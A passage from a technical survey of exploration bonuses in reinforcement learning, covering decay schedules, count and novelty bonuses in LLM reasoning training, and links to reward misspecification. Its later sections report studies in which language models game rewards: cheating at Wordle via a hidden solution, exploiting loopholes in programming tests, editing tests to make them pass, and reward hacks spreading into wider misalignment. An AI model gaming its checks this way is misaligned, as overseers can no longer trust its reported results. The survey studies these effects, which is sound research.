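EIPO did better still, beating task-only training with probability 0.65 (interval 0.62 to 0.67), compared with 0.49 for plain RND. It beat the decaying bonus with probability 0.59. In Carnival, EIPO increased the influence of the bonus late in training, when a decay schedule would have kept it low, and the score jumped at the same time.

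Chen and colleagues looked separately at the games where RND had beaten task-only training, to check whether EIPO had gained in easy games by doing worse in hard ones. The next table gives mean scores in those games relative to the task-only agent.

| Method | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 384.57 | 85.57 to 756.69 |
| RND with normalised task reward | 427.08 | 86.53 to 851.52 |
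| Decaying bonus | 383.83 | 84.19 to 753.17 |
| Separate policies | 1.54 | 1.09 to 2.12 |
| EIPO | 435.56 | 109.45 to 874.88 |

The decaying bonus used the normalised task reward, so it should be compared with 427.08, not 384.57. Those two figures differ by about 43, which is tiny compared with the intervals. Means this large probably come from a few games in which task-only agents score almost nothing, so we can learn little from them about a typical hard game.

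The agent with separate policies lost almost all the benefit of the bonus in these games. Chen and colleagues had adapted it from the decoupled method of Schäfer and colleagues, with a penalty to keep the exploration policy close to the task policy. EIPO also requires its two policies to be similar, so Chen and colleagues attribute its advantage to the constraint that compares the two policies' task returns. EIPO's gains were less consistent when they replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus. They suggest that RND may be the better bonus or that EIPO's settings may need to change with the bonus.

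### How sensitive agents are to the size and speed of decay

Schäfer and colleagues tested how much the weight and decay rate of the bonus matter in two small environments. In DeepSea, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid and reaches the goal only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. In Hallway, the agent must walk ten cells to a goal and stay there, even though there are ten more cells to explore beyond it. They ran each setting five times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

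One study varied λ, the weight on the exploration bonus, from 0.01 to 100. In the Hallway task, agents learned almost nothing when λ was very large or very small, and even a small change in λ could determine whether an agent learned. Bonuses that faded slowly disrupted training, while those that faded quickly had too little effect on exploration. Decoupled agents, which learn the task policy from a separate explorer's data, were generally less sensitive, but their results also varied in Hallway.

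For the count-based bonus, the test of decay is less informative than it looks. Schäfer and colleagues changed the amount k by which each visit raised the count, from 0.01 to 100. If the count starts at zero, the bonus on the nth visit is

1/√(kn) = (1/√k) × (1/√n).

Changing k therefore multiplies the bonus by the same factor on every visit, just as changing λ would. With k = 100 the bonus is a tenth of its usual size, and with k = 0.01 it is ten times as large. For bonuses based on neural networks, Schäfer and colleagues varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, which does change how quickly the bonus fades.

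With a fixed weight of 1, the same count bonus helped in one task and hurt in another. On a 14 × 14 DeepSea grid, an agent with the bonus had an average return of 0.94, compared with 0 for the task-only agent. In the Hallway task with the goal 30 cells away at the far end, the bonus lowered the average return from 0.28 to −0.33. A decoupled agent with the same bonus averaged 0.55 there, but an ordinary agent with a prediction-error bonus averaged 1.16. These averages cover all of training, so they depend on how fast an agent learned as well as how good its final policy was.

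Schäfer and colleagues also tried training an explorer on only the bonus, without the task reward. The task policy still learned to solve the small DeepSea grid from the explorer's data, even though the explorer never did well at the task. In a harder Hallway task, the task policy seemed to do worse because the two policies behaved too differently.

### Newer results on the weight of the bonus

Work from 2026 has not settled on a weight or schedule that suits every task. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the warning that a badly weighted bonus can make an agent perform worse than training on the task reward alone, and notes that most methods still use a fixed, hand-tuned weight. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says earlier research left open how the weight should change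 during training, and uses an evolutionary search to look for good schedules.

Two recent tests used agents built on large pretrained models. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) added a curiosity bonus to an agent that works with images and text. Weights from 0.1 to 0.3 worked best. A weight of 0.5 distracted the agent, and weights below 0.1 gave it too little reason to explore. The method also resets the bonus to keep it from fading too early.

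*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) compares agents on a simulated chemistry task that involved mixing paints. The agents trained with the usual bonus, half or double that amount, an RND bonus, or no bonus. The size of the bonus mainly affected the course of learning, and all the agents with a bonus ended at a similar level. The agent without one levelled off lower. It never had a bonus, so its result does not show how the other agents would have performed if the bonus had been removed after they learned the task.

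## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, and some add exploration bonuses to the reward. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only at the end. In mathematics, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of, for example, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

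Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight, and the algorithm gives each one an "advantage":

A = (reward − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

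A language model in training soon settles on the responses that work and stops trying others. Huang, Lu and colleagues found in *TRE* (2026) that the average probability of the most likely next token rose to about 0.99 on two reasoning tasks. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Song, Kempe and Munos compared training runs with sampling the same number of responses from the untrained starting model. The training runs solved questions faster at first but solved fewer in the end. They also produced fewer different answers to questions they had not yet solved, so the loss of variety had spread from solved questions to unsolved ones.

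In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended a GRPO run from 120 to 260 steps and saw a similar trade-off. Average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but the share of questions the model solved at least once in many attempts fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. To keep models trying new solutions, researchers have added bonuses for entropy, rare answers, RND errors and text with an unusual meaning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists these and others.

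### Counting reasoning steps with coin flips

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁷ texts of 100 tokens, so plain visit counts help as little here as they do with video frames. MERCI, the method in *Count Counts*, instead estimates counts with random numbers. Each time the model reaches a state, the algorithm draws 20 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A second network learns to predict these numbers from the state. Because the draws are random, its best prediction of each number, for a state with n visits, is the average of the n draws. The square of this average has an expected value of 1/n, so the mean square of the network's 20 outputs estimates 1/n. The second network is a copy of the language model with a small addition, so it can treat similar texts as partly familiar.

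Zhang and colleagues use 1/n as the variance of the reward estimate at that step. The chosen token determines the next state, so transitions add no uncertainty. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation for the whole response is the square root of the sum. For 400 steps with a variance of 1 each, this gives 20. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 400 and make long responses look far too attractive.

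The bonus in the experiments also divides by the length l of the response:

B = √((v₁ + v₂ + …)/l),

where the v's are the variances at the steps that count. Without filtering, a response of 4,000 tokens therefore earns no more than one of 400 tokens with the same variance at each step.

Three filters determine which steps count. In mathematics, the first keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest variance, and the second drops isolated tokens. The third removes material that does not help solve the problem, such as repetition, needless code and rare characters.

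The algorithm then standardises B within each group of responses, replaces negative values with zero, multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the advantage. A cap stops the bonus from raising a positive advantage by more than half or cancelling more than half of a negative one, so a wrong response keeps a negative advantage however novel it is. In the example with two right responses out of eight, the advantage of a right response can rise from 1.73 to at most 2.60, and that of a wrong response from −0.58 to at most −0.29.

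With a right-or-wrong reward, the cap also removes the bonus whenever the responses in a group are all right or all wrong. When they are all right, this prevents the reward for novelty from drawing the model away from correct answers. When they are all wrong, the model gets no bonus on questions it never solves, where exploration could help most.

### Why a shrinking bonus may keep its influence

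The estimate of 1/n falls as states become familiar, but MERCI's bonus does not fade by itself because the algorithm standardises it within each group. For example, if four responses have B values of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the first has a standardised bonus of 1.73, and this stays the same if all four values later fall to a tenth of their original size.

MERCI therefore needs a schedule for the bonus's weight, which rises for ten steps and then falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its maximum by step 200. But the GRPO runs in mathematics ended at step 120, when the weight was still 44% of its maximum. In those runs, the cap protected the reward for right answers more than the fading did.

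GRPO can also magnify a bonus that is added to the reward before standardisation. Suppose all eight responses are correct and four of them earn a novelty bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1.01 and 1, which standardise to advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if four responses had been correct and four wrong. *ExTra* (2026) therefore adds its bonus after standardisation and gives it only to correct responses.

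On six mathematics benchmarks, MERCI raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 40.5% to 42.2%, and the share of questions solved at least once from 65.8% to 67.4%. Without the filter for irrelevant material, these figures were 38.9% and 63.8%, both lower than with no bonus, so the bonus could do harm even with a cap. The comparison does not show whether the model trained without the filter earned more bonus as its accuracy fell.

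### A direct comparison of fading and lasting weights

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counts with a cruder abstraction. They converted each response into a short code and counted how often each code appeared, but most responses fell into the same few codes. They then turned to a bonus for responses that the model itself finds surprising:

b = −(average log probability of the response's tokens).

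A policy keeps earning this bonus as long as it keeps varying its text, much as it would with an entropy bonus. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a third of the size of the correctness reward, which was 1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one. The total reward could therefore be up to 1.33 for a right response and up to −0.67 for a wrong one.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps with several schedules for the bonus weight. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. For two of them, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for school students, it also gives the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts.

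| Bonus weight | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024, 16 attempts (%) | AIME 2025, 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 39.0 | 36.2 |
| Linear decay | 48.7 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Cosine decay | 49.7 | 44.9 | 40.7 |
| High, then suddenly removed | 50.6 | 48.5 | 40.3 |

The constant bonus did not improve average accuracy, and it lowered the chance of finding a right answer in 16 attempts. The model's entropy kept fluctuating. Standardisation may be part of the reason, since it can make the bonus decisive whenever all the responses to a question are right. But each AIME paper has only 30 questions, and Dai and colleagues report one score per schedule without an error range, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

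Abruptly removing the bonus gave the best average here, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge the score fell as the bonus disappeared. The difference is probably because the language model could already reach right answers without a bonus.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus that fades by itself. They trained several estimates of the expected reward on different samples of the data and used the standard deviation of the estimates as the bonus. The average bonus fell steadily during training, although its weight stayed constant. With 16 estimates, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

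### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues count only the final answer. This is practical in mathematics because even a large number of responses from the starting model contained, on average, fewer than 50 different answers per question. An answer that has appeared N times for a question receives a bonus of 1/√N, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

The model could earn this bonus by writing an unusual answer after its usual reasoning. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the bonus affects only the reasoning.

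This bonus fades, but it did not reliably improve test results. It helped the model solve more training questions. After training on problems of medium difficulty, however, Qwen-2.5-7B-Base scored 39.2% on the test questions with the bonus and 39.9% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalisation. A 1/√N bonus suits rewards that vary by chance, but a single check is enough to show that an answer is wrong, and the bonus still rewards further visits to it.

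Song and colleagues did better by subtracting a constant of 0.5 from the bonus, so that an answer's bonus is positive for its first three appearances and negative after the fourth. Final accuracy rose to 41.9%. As answers become familiar, their bonuses all approach −0.5 and so no longer favour one answer over another. But when all the responses in a group are right, the correctness advantages are zero and the negative bonus would push the model away from the right answer, so they set the bonus to zero in that case.

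Their other method uses a penalty that never fades. It penalises each response in a group according to how many of the others give the same answer. With eight responses and a weight of 0.2, replacing one of eight right answers with a wrong one reduces the total penalty by 0.35 but loses a reward of 1, so right answers remain the better choice under a lasting penalty of this size. The model's final accuracy was 41.2%. It solved 59.4% of questions at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 58.0% without the penalty.

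### Novelty only among right answers

Bonuses can also cancel out within a group of responses. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus for right responses to which a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning assigns low probability. The copy does not change, so a response that is unlikely under it stays unlikely. But the algorithm standardises the bonus among the right responses to the same question, so some gain, others lose, and the total is about zero. The bonus therefore favours unusual solutions over common ones without changing how much right answers are rewarded overall.

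*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) separates a novelty-seeking model, trained with an RND bonus, from a student model. Even with very large bonus weights, the student did better than the starting model. This is a weak test, because ordinary training without a bonus usually improves on the starting model too.

A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents improved more without a novelty bonus than with one. However, the run with the bonus stopped after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is only suggestive.

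### Entropy bonuses and meaningless text

Entropy bonuses do the clearest damage. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent with λ = 0.1 pulled the useless lever about once in 22,000 steps. With 150,000 useless levers instead of one, it would pull a useless lever on 87% of steps. A language model faces a similar choice at every token, because most of its vocabulary makes no sense at any given point.

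The errors also accumulate. If the model picks a senseless token with probability ε at each step, and one such token ruins the response, the chance of a sound response after T tokens is (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.001, that chance is 60% after 512 tokens and under 2% after 4,096.

Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With responses of up to 512 tokens, accuracy was 64.12% without a bonus. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 lowered it by 64.1 percentage points, to nearly zero. With a limit of 32 tokens, the same weight lowered accuracy by 30 points. On the MATH benchmark, small weights helped when responses were short, but every weight they tried lowered accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

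A smaller bonus weight of 0.001 made little difference in the main comparison. Accuracy on Countdown fell by 0.92 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.22 points for one with seven billion parameters. Rewarding variety only among plausible tokens, the most likely ones that together have 99% of the probability, worked better and raised the smaller model's accuracy to 66.96%.

A bonus weight that is safe for one dataset may be too high for another. *Magistral* (2025) reports that entropy fell during training on mathematics despite an entropy bonus, but rose too much with the same weight when the data also included programming. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy jumped after step 1,500 of a run with an entropy bonus. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that no constant weight is stable, because the strength of the tendency to lose variety varies during training. If the weight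 is too low, the model still stops exploring, and if it is too high, the model produces incoherent text.

Rewarding confidence, the opposite of entropy, can also fail. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied training without known answers, using rewards for confidence or for agreement between responses. With every method, performance rose at first and later fell. These rewards strengthen a model's existing preferences, which helps only if its confident answers tend to be right. The study used them in place of a correctness reward, so the result does not show what would happen if a small confidence bonus were added to one.

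### Short runs and the pull of the starting model

A language model that solves mathematics problems without tools receives only the question and its own text as input, so its environment contains no outside source of random novelty (a "noisy television"). But the model can produce noise itself by writing unlikely tokens, so MERCI filters out rare characters and needless code.

Training runs are also short. Dai and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a set of about 17,000, so in 300 steps the model saw each question four or five times and wrote about 36 responses to it. Asymptotic consistency describes behavior late in training, and such a run may end long before then. There is therefore little evidence that lasting novelty bonuses permanently harm language models. The most direct test is Dai and colleagues' comparison of schedules, which covers one small model.

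Some training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^((r + λb)/β).

Song and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, to 0.001. Halving a response's probability under the starting model then lowers its reward by only about 0.0007, so the penalty hardly discourages unusual solutions. A meaningless text of 500 tokens, each e⁵ times less likely than an ordinary one, would lose 2.5, which is more than the reward for a right answer. Dai and colleagues set this penalty to zero, as did Huang and colleagues, so nothing in either training objective kept the model close to its starting point.

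## Whether a lasting bonus is a case of reward misspecification

In AI alignment, reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designers want. An augmented reward with a lasting bonus seems to fit this definition, because the bonus never stops rewarding the agent for something that is not part of the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that makes the comparison precise.

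### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward, which the designers care about, with a proxy, which training uses in its place. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The definition assumes that both rewards follow fixed rules, so it applies to a bonus only late in training, when the bonus has settled at its floor.

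In the goal example, let R = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.02, which is above the threshold of 0.01. The extrinsic reward is the true reward and the augmented reward is the proxy. Wandering forever has an augmented return of 2 and an extrinsic return of 0, while walking straight to a goal ten steps away has an augmented return of 1.09 and an extrinsic return of 0.91. The two rewards are hackable because they rank these policies in opposite orders.

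The formulas for this example also cover every other policy, including those that reach the goal late or only sometimes. If a policy has an extrinsic return of J, its augmented return is

c/(1 − γ) + J × [1 − c/((1 − γ)R)].

With c = 0.02, the augmented return is 2 − J, so every improvement at the task lowers it. With c = 0.005, it is 0.5 + 0.5J, so policies have the same order under both rewards and no hacking is possible.

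### Why almost every bonus is hackable

An uneven bonus can be hackable even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1, lever C gives 0.5, and lever B gives none but has a lasting bonus. The table shows what happens at four bonus floors. A "mixture" is a policy that picks levers at random with fixed probabilities.

| Floor on B | Order by augmented reward | Is A still best? | Hackable with single levers? | Hackable with mixtures? |
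|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, C, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | A, then B and C tied | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | B, A, C | No | Yes | Yes |

At a floor of 0.3, for example, always pulling C earns 0.5 per step with or without the bonus. Pulling A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time earns less from the task (0.45) but more in augmented reward (0.615). Asymptotic consistency is weaker than unhackability because it requires the two rewards to agree only about the best policies.

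Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs of rewards are normally hackable. In any finite environment, if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent collects it, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the directions for two reward functions agree, some small change of policy increases one return and decreases the other. Considering only policies within some ε of the best return doesn't prevent this, however small ε is. A bonus can avoid this problem and still guide the agent if it preserves the whole ranking of policies, as potential-based shaping does.

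The result changes if the set of policies is finite, as when the agent must always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward then has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The floor of 0.5 is an example, because the proxy merely treats B and C as equals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. If the only policies are "always A" and "always B", their visit counts always lie on one line, and a bonus on B must preserve the order of the two levers, reverse it or make them equal.

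The theorem for finite sets shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a designer's chosen bonus may not produce it. Skalse and colleagues also point out that hackability does not guarantee hacking, since an agent may never come across the policies in question.

### The case that it is the same problem

In reward hacking, the true return often rises with the proxy return at first and later falls. A novelty bonus fits this pattern if it leads the agent through new corridors to the goal early on and later keeps the agent in front of the noisy screen.

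Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, and five of the proxies led to a low true reward. With one of these, the true aim was to shorten commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged a car onto a highway, but agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which let the more numerous highway cars go faster but stranded its passengers. With four of the nine proxies, behaviour changed this abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

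Most of these proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true returns less than 1% of the way through training and again when the proxy return was highest. The correlation was lower the second time but usually still high, and reward hacking still occurred. A designer who sees that an exploration bonus correlates with success in early episodes has therefore learned little about the policy it will eventually produce.

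*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this correlation into its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

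The goal example easily meets this definition. Let the base policy walk ten steps to the goal, with c = 0.02 as before. If we weight each step by its discount and count the time after the episode as zero reward, the correlation between extrinsic and augmented rewards is 0.998, but the best policy for the augmented reward never reaches the goal.

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true returns often rise before they fall. An example with three levers shows the mechanism. Lever A pays 1, B pays nothing but has a bonus that never falls below 1.1, and C pays nothing and has no bonus. The agent starts by pulling each lever a third of the time and always changes its probabilities in the direction that raises its augmented reward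 fastest.

At first the agent gains most by giving up C, and it shifts that probability to both A and B. By the time it has stopped pulling C, it pulls A 48% of the time, so its task reward has risen from 0.33 to 0.48 per step. It can then gain only by moving from A to B, which raises the augmented reward from 1.05 to 1.1 but lowers the task reward to zero. In larger environments, too, the agent improves at the task until it reaches a limit of this kind, and further training may then make it worse at the task.

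Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is with proxies that have the form of an augmented reward. They drew a true reward R₀ and another reward R₁ at random, and then used mixtures

(1 − t)R₀ + tR₁.

For t below 1, dividing (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁ by 1 − t gives R₀ + λR₁, with λ = t/(1 − t), and leaves the best policies unchanged. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. R₁ in these experiments was random and did not measure novelty, so the figure does not estimate how often exploration bonuses have this effect. But the result shows that a fixed extra reward can lower the true return even if nobody designed it to.

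Researchers increased the pressure on the agent in two ways, one of which was to reduce the weight of an entropy bonus. Such a bonus, which never fades, can therefore also hold an agent back from exploiting some other flaw in its reward.

A flawed reward influences a policy more when task reward is scarce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied small language models that could either solve problems or exploit a loophole, and that had gone back to honest solutions for a while. When the experimenters limited how many correct responses counted in each update, the models returned to the loophole sooner, and tighter limits made this happen earlier. Designers add exploration bonuses mainly to tasks where honest reward is scarce.

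### Do stronger agents fare worse?

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats it as established that hacking gets worse as models get smarter. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, found the opposite trend. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for the stronger ones, though never zero.

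The disagreement may come down to whether doing the task properly also earns the highest proxy reward. A program that meets its full specification passes every visible test, so a better programmer has no need to cheat. The same is true in the maze if the bonus floor is below the threshold, where a more skilful agent reaches the goal faster. Above the threshold, no policy that reaches the goal maximizes the augmented reward, so greater skill makes the agent better at avoiding the goal.

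The kind of error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models with several imperfect automatic graders. When a grader scored some responses too high, the gap between proxy and true reward widened from the first steps. Graders that scored too low, or slightly too high overall, did no harm. An equal bonus floor in a continuing task is also harmless.

*What Broke & Why* describes a language model that received extra rewards for certain features of its responses, in addition to a reward for correctness. It reports that by step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. It suggests giving the extra rewards only for correct answers, because changing the weights would move the problem elsewhere. *ExTra* applies the same rule to its exploration bonus.

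### What the designer of a bonus knows

For an exploration bonus, the true reward is not a mystery. The designer wrote it down, the environment supplies it at every step, and it is already part of the training signal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the proxy gap of a policy as its proxy return minus its true return. For an augmented reward, this is

J(π) + λB(π) − J(π) = λB(π),

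or simply the weighted bonus that the policy collects. A designer can record this number and the extrinsic return throughout training, save the policy with the highest extrinsic return, and delete the bonus at any time.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also distinguishes the largest gap any policy could have from the gap a particular learning algorithm reaches. A maze may contain a screen worth a huge bonus that the agent never finds, and the designer's records show only the gap the agent reaches.

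Bad policies are much harder to recognise without access to the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested whether automatic detectors could do it by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each of the three detectors whose results they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

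Karwowski and colleagues offer a safeguard for designers who don't know the true reward but can bound how far its direction differs from the proxy's. Their method stops training before any true reward within that bound could fall. It prevented every decline in their experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. A designer who can measure the extrinsic return doesn't need to accept this loss.

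As with EIPO, measuring the task return is uninformative if the agent has never found the goal. Deleting the bonus also removes any help it provided.

The usual remedy for a flawed proxy is also a poor fit for exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues prevent hacking by penalising a policy for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true return of −2,280. Training on the proxy without the penalty lowered the return to −57,380, while training with the best version of the penalty raised it to −1,150. But their guarantee does not cover policies that visit states the base policy never visits, and the purpose of an exploration bonus is to encourage such visits.

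### When the extrinsic reward is wrong too

In alignment, the extrinsic reward is itself a proxy for what people want. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Circling maximised the agent's extrinsic reward, so an exploration bonus that faded perfectly would still have left it as the best policy under that reward.

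The augmented reward can thus differ from the extrinsic reward, and the extrinsic reward can differ from human intent. Asymptotic consistency fixes only the first mismatch. It also does not rule out damage along the way, such as an agent destroying itself because it has to try everything.

A good bonus may even make the other mismatch worse, because exploring agents also find loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where a model could look it up. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered this. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated in later games.

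### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

A mismatch between the two rewards is not always a mistake. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued in papers from 2009 on that the designer's goal and the agent's reward serve different purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly distinguishes a designer's preferences from the learning signal the designer gives a separate agent.

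Let F measure how well the agent's whole history serves the designer. The optimal reward is then

r* = the reward r that maximises the expected value of F when the agent learns from r.

If the agent could always work out the best behaviour, no reward would produce a higher F than F itself. A real agent may have too little time, memory or foresight to do this, and a different reward may then lead to a higher F. Sorg, Singh and Lewis made this argument in a 2010 paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

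For example, suppose an agent lives in four rooms arranged in a circle and looks only one move ahead. One room contains food, and each time the agent eats it, new food appears at random in one of the other three rooms. The agent can't see into a room until it enters and can't reason about food it doesn't see. If it is rewarded only for eating, it has no reason to leave an empty room. Adding a small bonus that grows with the time since its last visit to a room makes it walk around the circle forever, finding food every two moves on average.

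This bonus must not fade, because without it the agent would stop moving and go hungry. A smarter agent would not need the bonus, because it would work out for itself that walking in circles brings food.

Under this argument, the designer tests how much F the agent achieves with each reward, rather than whether the two rewards agree. The result depends on the agent's limits, and a reward that suits a weak agent may fail with a stronger one, as happened with the larger networks in the traffic simulation. A designer who keeps a lasting bonus on these grounds therefore has to repeat the test whenever the agent improves.

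### Habits after the bonus has gone

If the designer deletes the bonus, the training objective is again the task alone. Agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action are then guaranteed to lose habits learned from the bonus, provided they keep trying every action. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved that SARSA converges regardless of the agent's initial estimates, so it also converges from estimates inflated by a bonus.

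Take an agent beside the goal that learns with Q-learning and has come to value waiting at 2 and entering the goal at 1. Without the bonus, each further step of waiting multiplies the estimate for waiting by

1 − α(1 − γ),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.999, so the estimate takes about 690 steps to fall to 1. The agent then enters the goal.

An agent that has never found the goal, by contrast, has no reason to stay in front of the screen or to leave, because every action it knows there now has a value of zero. If it adjusts its action probabilities directly and gets no reward in any episode, it may continue as before, because no action does better than another.

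No such guarantee covers neural networks in general, and experiments give mixed results. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned a rule of conduct from people and then continued training in an environment that rewarded only task completion. Networks that trained only on new experience went from breaking the rule less than 0.7% of the time to breaking it 99.9% of the time. Five encounters with each situation were enough to raise violations above 99% at every learning rate tested. Networks that also kept training on all their earlier experience hardly ever broke the rule, before or after the change.

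Many reinforcement learning agents train on stored experience. If the stored rewards include an old bonus, the agent may keep learning from it after the designer has set the bonus weight λ to zero. Storing the task reward and the bonus separately avoids this.

Language models can quickly stop using a reward hack without losing the ability to use it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks whose tests had three loopholes. The model began to exploit them regularly after about 164 steps, and by step 180 about 40% of its solutions passed the flawed tests while failing the full ones. The researchers then switched to a reward based on the full tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

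When the flawed tests were brought back after 80 steps with the better reward, the model was regularly exploiting them again after 22 steps. While it was behaving well, it could still explain, when asked, why a faulty solution would pass. The faster return may partly reflect general progress in programming, since the model had trained for much longer by then. The experiment used only one model.

A hack may survive training aimed at something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models that had learned to edit the tests instead of fixing their programs. After further training on synthetic documents, these models still made impossible tests pass more often than models that had never learned to hack. The documents did not reward honest solutions, so the result does not show whether the habit would survive training that did.

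Reward hacking can also spread to new tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up a 2025 finding by Anthropic. According to its summary of that finding, models that discovered reward hacks while training on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Beigi and colleagues found that the better their model could recognise and explain loopholes, the more often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. This was a correlation across saved versions of the model, and both measures rose during training.

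The effect does not always appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and found no misaligned answers on its main measure. It did find more activity in an internal feature it associates with a "toxic persona".

None of these experiments used an exploration bonus, and the comparison is weakest here. A language model that edits a test was trained on a lot of human text in which people call such behaviour cheating, and this may be why the habit spreads to other kinds of misconduct. An agent trained only in a maze has not learned to associate standing in front of a screen with cheating. It might look for screens in other mazes, but there is little reason to expect it to become deceptive.
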